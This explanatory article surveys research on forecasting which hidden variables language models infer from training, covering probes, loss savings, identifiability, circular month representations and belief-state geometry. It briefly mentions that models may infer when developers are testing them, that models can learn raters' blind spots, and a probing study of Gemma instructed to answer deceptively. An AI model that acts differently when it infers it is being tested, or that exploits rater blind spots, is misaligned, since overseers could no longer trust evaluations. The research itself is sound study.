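# Forecasting which hidden variables AI models will infer from their training

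## What a hidden variable is and what counts as forecasting it

Neural networks trained to predict text often learn to track facts that don't appear explicitly in their training data. Researchers use statistics and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, to study which facts these are and whether they can be predicted in advance. This matters for AI safety because the facts can include what a model's developers reward and when they are testing it.

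*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, describes an early and clear case. The researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, and its only task was to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character. No label marked a review as favourable or unfavourable, yet one of the network's 4,096 units came to track the difference. A cut-off on that unit's value sorted film reviews from another website into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy.

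Whether the reviewer liked the product is a *hidden variable* (a latent variable, in statistics), meaning a quantity or fact that shapes the training data but that the model never receives as an input or a label. Pleased customers write different words from annoyed ones, and the network had only those words to learn from. Evidence that reaches a model only through a hidden variable's effect on the training text or rewards is called an *indirect training signal*.

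### Where the signal comes from

Large language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

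Finetuning continues training on a much smaller dataset, often example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining text reflects the people and processes that produced it, a finetuning set reflects how someone chose the examples, and reinforcement learning scores reflect the grader's actual standards, which may differ from the ones its designers wrote down.

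A model can also work out a hidden variable from its prompt, the text in front of it at the moment of use. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest, although nothing in the prompt mentions nationality as the topic. On their account, a pretraining document keeps to one underlying concept, so a model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the early sentences. It does the same with a prompt:

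p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

As the examples accumulate, the weight p(concept | prompt) piles up on a single concept. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

When a model instead infers something from its training data, the evidence may be scattered across thousands of documents. That evidence acts by changing the model's parameters, and none of it needs to be present when the model answers. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* when the prompt contains neither the evidence nor the reasoning steps.

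Many real cases mix the two. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named the writer Kelsey Piper as the author each time she gave it an unpublished 150-word snippet of her work. Her style was in the prompt, but the link between that style and her name must have come from training, and the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

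### Represented, used, stated

Saying that a model "has inferred" a variable can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. A variable is *represented* if an observer can read it from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. It is *used* if it changes the model's behaviour. It is *stated* if the model can put it into words. The sentiment unit represents sentiment, and Radford and colleagues showed that the network also used it. When they held the unit at a positive value during text generation, the network produced praise, and at a negative value it mostly produced complaints. The network could only continue reviews, so nobody could ask it to state what it had learned.

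The usual test for representation is a *linear probe*. A researcher runs the model on texts for which the answer is known, records the activations h at some layer, and fits a simple predictor

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the fitted weights and g turns the result into a number or a set of class probabilities. The score comes from texts left out of the fitting. For two classes it is often the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For a numerical variable it is usually R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for.

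A high score can mislead, because the probe itself can learn the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. On the real task of naming parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a more flexible one, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the flexible one 92.8%. The flexible probe's success on the real task is therefore very weak evidence about the network under study. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real and random tasks *selectivity*, and measuring it can change a conclusion. Probes on the first layer of their network were more accurate than probes on the second, but those on the second were clearly more selective.

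A probe's score also depends on how much the input itself reveals about the hidden variable. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what a stated set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input. Garg trained small models to pool the results of several studies. The hidden variable was how much the true effect varied between studies. When the character of the data changed, the probe's R² for this variable fell from 0.64 to 0.34, and the ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40. The model therefore recovered about 85% of the available information in both conditions, although the drop in R² alone could suggest that its representation had broken down.

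The same check makes the sentiment unit somewhat less impressive. A conventional classifier built on short word sequences and trained on labelled reviews scored 91.87% on reviews of the same films, so sentiment could mostly be predicted from simple features of the text. The network's result is still surprising because it condensed this information into one number without any labels.

None of these controls shows that a model uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions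 deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The order was the same when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, but the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

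*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a clearer gap between reading a variable and using it to control behaviour. A Gemma model's activations carried a readable signal of whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised or existed only on paper, but pushing the activations along that signal did not reliably change the model's risky choices. Negative results also need care, because a low probe score does not prove that a variable is absent. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour that survives the removal of a signal may depend on a second copy of it.

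Stating a variable is a further step beyond representing it, and training after pretraining strongly affects it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave German texts to six pretrained models and their assistant versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A general bias towards "human" can't explain the reversed rankings, because it would shift every text equally. The later training made these answers worse on average, but it corrected answers to a different question, whether a statement containing a negation is true. Several pretrained models had answered that question poorly, even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly. So we can correctly forecast that a model will represent something without knowing what it will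 say about it.

### What lowers the loss

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposed two principles for predicting abilities that models do not yet show. The first is that if an ability would lower the training loss, it will probably appear in later models, even if current ones show little sign of it. The second is that as models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones.

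In hindsight, the loss principle explains the kind of prompt inference in the Marie Curie example well, since working out what a passage is doing helps a model predict how it continues. It explains step-by-step reasoning less well, which made small models worse at many tasks and large ones better. That pattern fits the principle about heuristics, because answering directly works better until a model can reason step by step reliably. Steinhardt was writing about abilities in general, and used the principles to argue, for example, that models would learn the blind spots of the people who rate them. But inferring a hidden variable is also an ability, and we can apply the loss principle to it by calculating how much the inference would lower the loss.

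Suppose a corpus has two equally common kinds of author. Where either "while" or "whilst" would do, one kind writes "whilst" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A model with no idea who is writing can do no better than 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats. With the author known, the average loss on that choice is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

which saves 0.368. If the choice comes up at one token in 10,000, the average saving over the whole corpus is about 0.00004 nats per token. For a model whose average loss is 2 nats, that is an improvement of roughly one part in 50,000. Even this is an upper limit, because the model has to infer the author from the earlier text. If that text supports only 80% confidence, the best achievable loss on the choice is 0.573 and two thirds of the saving is gone.

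A variable that had the same effect at one token in 100 would save a hundred times as much. Frequency matters so much for forecasting because the savings add up over every token that a variable affects. A slight influence on many words can therefore outweigh a strong influence on one. For example, a reviewer's opinion affects most sentences of a review, while their shoe size affects almost none unless they are reviewing shoes.

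Research on the order of learning fits this picture. Barez and colleagues report that language models acquire words in an order that depends mainly on word frequency, and that networks learn simple statistics, such as how often single words and pairs occur, before more intricate ones. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the pressure from the loss in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They measured how sensitive the loss was to changes along the directions where probes found each of 12 linguistic properties, using two small open models at 19 points during pretraining. The first clear peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. The result is encouraging but narrow, because properties such as part of speech and word frequency are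 very different from an author's character.

The loss principle describes only a tendency. Steinhardt noted that the loss may level off before a model needs the ability, or that another ability may serve the same purpose. In the "whilst" example, if topic and author are correlated, a model might track the document's topic and never represent the author. Models with the same total loss can also have learned different things. Xie and colleagues trained models of different sizes on artificial data and found that the larger ones were better at inferring concepts from prompts even when the pretraining loss was the same.

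### When the data cannot decide

Some hidden structures can't be distinguished from each other using the training data, no matter how much of it there is. *Identifiability* is the question of whether two structures could be distinguished if the data were unlimited.

If the same two kinds of author write documents that each contain the choice between "while" and "whilst" exactly once, half the documents will have "whilst". A world with only one kind of author, who flips a fair coin each time, produces the same data. No model could tell the two worlds apart, and trying to would not lower its loss. If each document contains the choice twice, the data differ, because the two kinds of author make the same choice both times in 82% of documents, compared with 50% for the coin-flippers.

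But a third world now fits just as well. In it, 32% of authors always write "whilst", 32% never do, and 36% flip a coin each time. This world matches the one with two kinds of author on documents with up to three choices, and first differs from it on documents with four.

| Hidden structure | One choice: "whilst" | Two choices: both the same | Four choices: all "whilst" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
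| All authors flip a coin | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| Two kinds (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.3281 |
| Three kinds (always, never, coin) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.3425 |

So a forecaster needs to know the number of documents, but how much evidence each one holds about the same hidden fact can matter more. Xie and colleagues' proof about prompts has a similar requirement. Its guarantee holds if the true concept is *distinguishable*, meaning that its predictions differ from those of every other concept by more than the error from stringing unrelated examples together. Each further example is then evidence against the other concepts, but more examples don't change the odds between two concepts that predict the same text.

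Even a favourable result leaves some ambiguity, since nothing in the data determines which kind of author is "kind one". *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, hidden concepts can be recovered up to relabelling and a transformation of each concept's scale. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), which studies next-token prediction, also allows for a class of equivalent answers. A swapped sign or a stretched scale matters little in practice, because a linear probe can adjust for both. Ambiguity between different structures is more serious, because the outcome then depends on something other than the data, such as the network's bias towards simple patterns or, in finetuning, what pretraining had already made plausible.

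### What a forecast has to contain

Radford and colleagues did not forecast their sentiment unit. They chose product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, but they wrote that it was unclear whether such a low-level task would produce one, and they found the single unit when they inspected the network. The loss principle easily explains the unit in hindsight, but it would explain many other findings just as easily, since inferring almost any fact about an author lowers the loss a little.

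A forecast therefore has to be made before the result exists. But Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs of new behaviour is retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, work out what to look for, and then look for it in saved copies from earlier in training.

The forecast also has to name the variable and the level, for a given model and dataset. For example, "a linear probe will sort unseen film reviews with at least 90% accuracy" could turn out to be false, whereas "the network will learn about customers" is too vague to test. The probe forecast doesn't cover whether the network uses the information or could report it.

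Finally, someone has to be able to score it against a baseline. The baseline for the measurement is what simple features of the text already predict, and the baseline for the forecaster is what a person would get right with no insight into the individual case. Suppose nine out of ten variables that researchers test turn out to be represented. A forecaster who says "90%" every time will have an average squared error of 0.09 (0.01 in nine cases and 0.81 in the tenth). To show more insight than that, a forecaster needs a lower error, which is possible only by picking out the variables that the model will fail to infer.

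## The geometry of dates and places, predicted from word statistics

Dates and places are a convenient first case for forecasting. The order of the months and the position of Chicago are known, so researchers can check what a model has inferred against the right answer. These variables also have an unusually complete theory, which derives the shape of the representation from word counts in the training text. Researchers had been finding maps and calendars in text for years before anyone developed this theory.

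### Maps and calendars found in text

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) tested the hypothesis that "cities that are located together are debated together." If Memphis shares more passages with Nashville than with Chicago, and other cities follow the same pattern, then shared contexts roughly indicate the distances between cities, and those distances are enough to draw a map. They applied latent semantic analysis, which gives each word a list of 300 numbers summarising the contexts it appears in, to samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers. They compared these lists for every pair among 50 large US cities, then used a standard algorithm to place the cities on a plane so that similar ones lay close together.

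The maps were crude but clearly better than chance. Their two-dimensional correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The average of 28 maps that students in Memphis drew from memory scored 0.56. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, and that convention alone might have produced the result. So the researchers also counted how often the cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text, which gave a correlation of 0.32.

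A mirror image of the United States has the same distances between cities, so this method can't distinguish east from west. A linear probe avoids the problem because its labels fix the orientation.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used such probes on Meta's Llama-2 language models. They collected tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and creative works, ran each through the models, and trained probes to predict its coordinates or date from the activations at its last token. The table gives R² on names and headlines left out of the probes' training, using activations from 60% of the way through each model's layers.

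| Model (parameters) | World places | US places | New York City places | Historical figures, year of death | Songs, films and books, release date | News headlines, date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

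Larger models scored higher in every column, and more flexible probes added little. But Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a model could reach such scores without a map if it only represented which country each place is in. The probe could then learn each country's location from the labels and put every place at its country's centre. To check, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the largest model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong spot, which the researchers called weak evidence for a map inside the model.

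Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, added a baseline that shows how much of this is in simple word statistics. It uses *static word embeddings*, which give each word a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it. On the same places and people, averaging the embeddings of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the smallest Llama-2. Embeddings of specific Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse places that share a name, reached about 0.8 on both. The clues can be indirect. For example, the names of places further east had embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred".

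Llama-2 was still much more precise, with half of its predictions falling within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia embeddings. Yet most of its advantage over averaged word embeddings came from choosing the right country or century. Within countries, its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, and when Barenholtz left out whole continents, no representation predicted them well. "Map" is therefore a generous description. The result still helps forecasters, because if fixed word statistics contain so much of the geography, someone could work out a good part of it before training a language model.

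*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), reported the other observation that needed explaining. They broke the activations of two language models into many small components, grouped components that pointed in similar directions, and looked at the shape each group made. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, and in Mistral 7B the days and months did too. They hadn't derived these circles beforehand. They scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on how far each was from being a combination of simpler features, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

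### From word counts to waves

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived these shapes from the text. Their raw material is *co-occurrence*, meaning how often two words appear near each other. Let P_ab be the probability of finding words a and b together in a short window of text, and P_a and P_b the probabilities of the two words separately. If words fell independently of each other, P_ab would equal P_a P_b. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from that:

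M*_ab = (P_ab − P_a P_b) / [½ (P_ab + P_a P_b)] ≈ ln(P_ab / (P_a P_b))

A pair that appears together twice as often as chance gets 0.67, a pair that appears half as often gets −0.67, and every entry lies between −2 and 2.

The next step links this matrix to what a model learns. Word2vec, a well-known algorithm for making static embeddings, pulls together the vectors of words that co-occur and pushes others apart. In earlier work, Karkada and other colleagues had shown that the outcome is close to the best approximation of M* that vectors of a given length allow. That approximation comes from the matrix's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix only rescales, so that M*φ = λφ, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. Component μ of the embedding of word a is then

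w_aμ = φ_aμ √|λ_μ|

and an embedding with d components keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Anyone who has the word counts can therefore compute the embedding's geometry without training anything.

In general this takes a computer, and the output is a long list of numbers. The months allow a shortcut because people write about them in a regular way. Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two months appear together, relative to what chance would predict from how common each word is, depends only on the time between them. By this measure, January and February co-occur as strongly as May and June. This property is called *translation symmetry*, because moving every month along by the same amount leaves the table unchanged. In symbols, M*_ab = C(distance between a and b), where the function C is the *kernel*.

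The assumption is only approximately true, but it's easy to check. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested it in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a sample of 17 million words from Wikipedia. They replaced the value for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart, and these averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the original values.

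Translation symmetry turns the eigenvectors into waves. Take a list of numbers whose entry for the month at position x is cos(kx), and multiply it by the matrix. The result for that month adds up the contributions of all the months s steps away:

Σ_s C(|s|) cos(k(x + s)) = cos(kx) · Σ_s C(|s|) cos(ks)

The right-hand side has no sine term because a step forward and an equal step back cancel. The final sum is the same for every month, so the matrix only rescales the wave. The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the sum is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for sin(kx), with the same eigenvalue. The wave must join up with itself at the end of the year, so it must complete a whole number of cycles. Apart from the fastest wave, which alternates from month to month, each frequency contributes one cosine and one sine of equal strength.

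### Why the months form a circle

How strong each wave is depends on the kernel. Karkada and colleagues found that the excess co-occurrence of months falls off roughly exponentially with distance, as exp(−Δx/σ), where σ sets how quickly. They put the year on an interval from −1 to 1, so twelve months have length 2, and they add the contributions of neighbouring years, since an April is close to the next January as well as to the last one. The allowed frequencies are k_n = πn, and in the limit of many closely spaced points the amplitude of wave n is

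a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²))

Suppose σ = 0.5, which means that the excess shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every three months of separation. Then 2σ = 1, and

a_1 = √(1 / (1 + 0.25π²)) = √(1/3.47) ≈ 0.54

a_2 = √(1 / (1 + 0.25 · 4π²)) = √(1/10.87) ≈ 0.30

a_3 = √(1 / (1 + 0.25 · 9π²)) = √(1/23.21) ≈ 0.21

Twelve points are not many, but the exact formula for a year of twelve months gives similar values of 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23.

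Principal components, the directions along which a set of points varies most, come in order of amplitude. The first two are therefore the cosine and sine that complete one cycle a year, and together they place month number m at

√(2/12) · (0.54 cos(30° · m), 0.54 sin(30° · m))

Since cos² + sin² = 1, every month is the same distance from the centre, and each is 30 degrees further round than the one before, so the months form a circle in calendar order. With the exact twelve-month amplitudes, these two components account for about 56% of the variation among the months. The third component is a wave with two cycles a year, which bends the circle into a saddle that researchers in this field compare to a Pringle crisp.

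The circle appears for any positive σ, not just 0.5, because a_n always falls as n grows. The yearly wave therefore comes first, and σ only changes how much the faster waves add.

Years of history differ from the periodic case because the sequence has two ends, so the sine and cosine no longer share a frequency. With σ = 0.5, the first two frequencies are 2.29 and 3.47, whereas both are π in the periodic case, and the amplitudes become 0.66 and 0.50. The years therefore lie along an open, bent curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also finds a curved representation of time in Llama-2's activations for the titles of songs, films and books.

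### Testing the predictions

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on three kinds of model. They made static embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in a 2.7-billion-word corpus of English Wikipedia. They also used activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and, for US states, vectors from EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. As the theory predicted, the months formed a circle and the years formed an open curve in both the word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B.

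The researchers estimated σ from the word counts, not the embeddings, so the theory predicted the shape from the corpus. It gave the right frequencies and relative amplitudes but usually the wrong overall scale. The simple version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

The theory also predicts shapes beyond the known ones. If every component is a wave, plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by a point that swings side to side at one rate and up and down at another. The Wikipedia embeddings of years traced such curves, and so did the 365 calendar dates when the researchers treated phrases like "January 1" as single words. The curves for years had kinks at the two world wars. The theory assumes that co-occurrence depends only on distance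 in time, but so many articles discuss the war years that this doesn't hold for them.

Another new prediction concerned linear probes. To read off a date, a probe has to build a straight line out of waves, and each faster wave improves the fit. Let ε² be the average squared error as a fraction of the variation in the true values. For points evenly spaced on a periodic grid with D dimensions, the best probe on the top r components satisfies, in the limit of many points,

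ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r / V_D)^(1/D) − √D/2]

where V_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. For time, D = 1 and V_1 = 2, so 21 components keep the error below about 6%, and doubling the number of components roughly halves the bound. On a two-dimensional map, halving it takes about four times as many.

To test the rate, the researchers took the embeddings of years since 1900 and repeatedly trained probes on 60 of them. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on the other years peaked when the probe had about as many components as training examples. Such a peak is a familiar problem with this kind of fitting, and a penalty on large weights removed it.

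This helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed fewer of the leading components of the activations to rank places and dates than to give accurate values. A few slow waves are enough for a rough order, but exact positions need many more.

The map of US states was a looser test. The states are irregular in size and spacing, so Karkada and colleagues had no formula to apply. They assumed that co-occurrence falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of the 48 contiguous states, chose the kernel's two parameters by eye, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country, and the components of all three models looked similar. However, the comparison was only visual. The researchers also had to leave out Gemma's strongest component because it tracked whether a state's name took two tokens, as "New York" does. A forecast that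 this component would be geographic would have been wrong, although geography did appear in weaker components.

### Erasing the months' own statistics

The explanation so far seems to depend on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to exactly what chance would give, which made all the month-month entries of M* zero. They left the rest of the matrix unchanged and computed embeddings with 1,000 components.

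The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the researchers left out "May" when they computed the components because it is also a common verb. The similarities between the months' embeddings were close to the original values of the erased entries.

The information survived because many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word a has a favourite time of year t_a, and its probability at time t is

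P(a | t) = P(a) · [1 + g(t − t_a)]

where g is a bump centred on zero that averages to zero over the year. If the time of year is the only thing linking two words, then averaging over the year gives

P(a, b) = P(a) P(b) · [1 + K(t_a − t_b)]

where K depends only on how far apart the two favourite times are. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the hidden variable and no longer a separate assumption, and it covers every seasonal word as well as the twelve months.

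This also explains the robustness. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Only 144 entries of the matrix pair months with months, and each is between −2 and 2, so erasing them can't change any eigenvalue by more than 24, however many other words there are. With enough seasonal words, the leading waves barely change and the months keep their positions on them.

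Karkada and colleagues checked this with much smaller matrices. With the month-month entries still at zero, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, didn't recover the order. The reconstruction error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words. One weakness is that they picked the seasonal words by how strongly each one related to the embeddings of the months. The experiment shows that these words carry information about the calendar, but not that someone could have found them without knowing about months.

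This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to keep a model from learning a variable. Deleting the sentences that state a relationship most directly may have little effect if thousands of other words depend on the same hidden fact. The important factor, as with the saving in loss, is how many words the variable affects.

### What models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, by asking them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have this geometry without being able to do the task.

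In the two better models, the researchers then changed the activation at the word for the starting day. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answers towards the new starting day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the position on the circle affected the output.

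A model can represent the months as a circle and still calculate with them by ordinary addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The months again had a circular representation, but the model first added six and eight to get fourteen, then converted fourteen to February. The features it used for the sum repeated every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. The circle may represent which month the question mentions, while a general addition mechanism does the calculation. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the circle would probably still have guessed the wrong method of calculation.

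The space between the points also means less than the picture suggests. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation slightly towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the circle were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved an early-layer activation steadily around a smooth curve drawn through the seven days. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states.

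They found the same small shifts for time of day, of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it in a different direction that did track the time of day changed the prediction by one to two hours. The theory of Karkada and colleagues is consistent with this, because it derives positions for existing words and doesn't require the gaps between them to mean anything.

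### How good a forecast this is

The theory explains the shape much more specifically than the general principle that models learn whatever lowers the loss. It uses counts that anyone with the corpus can make to predict the order of the months, the frequencies and the relative amplitudes. It could also have been wrong, because the predicted circle would have been distorted or absent if the co-occurrence of months had depended on something other than the time between them. The curve for years, for example, was distorted around the world wars.

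The timing is less impressive, because researchers had already seen the circles and the linear maps when Karkada and colleagues derived them. Someone with no theory could also have guessed that a model would keep the months in order. The Lissajous curves and the rate at which decoding error falls are more to the theory's credit, because a casual guesser would not have predicted them.

Its extension to other symmetries has produced perhaps the best example of a prediction made before the evidence was found. Two other researchers had reported that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reasoned that if the co-occurrence of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the sphere should be only the slowest-varying set of waves, and finer patterns should follow in a definite order. They found that order in five of the seven models they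 examined, although the models had finished training long before the prediction was made.

The same work shows how much hindsight can influence these predictions. Storan and colleagues also derived the arrangement of major and minor chords from their statistics in Bach's chorales, but they ignored some components that the mathematics allows because they already knew that the embeddings hardly contained them. For the stars, they screened 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence matched position in the sky. In a general Wikipedia sample about 130 times as large as the four books, the correlation was only 0.01. A forecast of this kind therefore needs the right text as well as the right theory, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models.

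The proofs apply to static word embeddings. Experiments show that the results carry over to language models, which seems reasonable because networks tend to learn simple statistics first, but nobody has derived this. The clearest gap in the theory is context. In a static embedding, "May" has one position that mixes the month with the verb, so it sits away from the circle of months. Gemma 2 2B also misplaces "May" when given the word alone, but in the sentence "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades as the activations pass through the layers. A matrix with one row per word can't describe that process, and it doesn't help explain broader effects of training, such as finetuned models that act as if it were the nineteenth century.

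The most serious limitation for forecasting is that the analyst has to suspect the variable first. To predict the circle, someone must pick out twelve words, put them in order and decide that the time between them is what matters. An analyst could instead compute the eigenvectors of the whole matrix with no variable in mind, but would then have thousands of unnamed components to interpret. Storan and colleagues also point out that many families of words will have no such symmetry. An analyst can have a list of the hidden variables in advance only by generating the training data from a random process whose hidden states are known.

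## Belief states in data from a known random process

Researchers who generate their own training data usually use a *hidden Markov model*, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The network receives only the symbols. Because the researchers know the process, they can calculate how likely each hidden state is after every possible sequence of symbols. This gives them a much more detailed forecast than usual, which they can test by checking whether the network's activations contain those probabilities.

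### Two updates by hand

Suppose a writer is either calm or excited and ends every sentence with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The writer uses an exclamation mark with probability 0.1 when calm and 0.6 when excited. After each sentence, the writer's mood changes with probability 0.1.

A reader who knows these numbers but can't see the mood starts at 50% for each. The first sentence ends with an exclamation mark. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence:

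P(excited) = (0.5 · 0.6) / (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.1) ≈ 0.857

The mood may change before the next sentence, so the probability that the writer is excited for the second one is

0.857 · 0.9 + 0.143 · 0.1 ≈ 0.786

The second sentence ends with a full stop, which has probability 0.4 from an excited writer and 0.9 from a calm one. The same two steps give

P(excited) = (0.786 · 0.4) / (0.786 · 0.4 + 0.214 · 0.9) ≈ 0.620

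0.620 · 0.9 + 0.380 · 0.1 ≈ 0.596

The reader's *belief state* is now 0.596 for excited and 0.404 for calm. These two numbers summarize everything in the past that helps predict the future. For example, the probability that the third sentence ends with an exclamation mark is 0.596 · 0.6 + 0.404 · 0.1 ≈ 0.398. Counting exclamation marks is not enough to find the belief state, because their order matters. A full stop followed by an exclamation mark would have given a probability of 0.708 for excited.

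For any hidden Markov model, each symbol x has a matrix T^(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the next one is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the observer had given to x.

### From belief states to a fractal

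With two hidden states, one number specifies a belief state, so all the belief states lie on a line. With three, they lie in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three.

The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In its best-known version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer's belief state starts at the centre of the triangle, and a first symbol A moves it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would move it to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), close to the corner, while a B would move it to about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

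Each symbol has a fixed rule that moves every point in the triangle, squeezing the triangle into a smaller one nearer a corner. After many symbols, the reachable belief states therefore form a shape made of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last symbol. Each copy is made of three smaller copies, and so on, so the shape is a fractal.

### Looking for the fractal in a network

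*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) derived this fractal from the process and then looked for it in a trained network. The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with four layers and 64 activations per position in each layer. Its only task was to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols.

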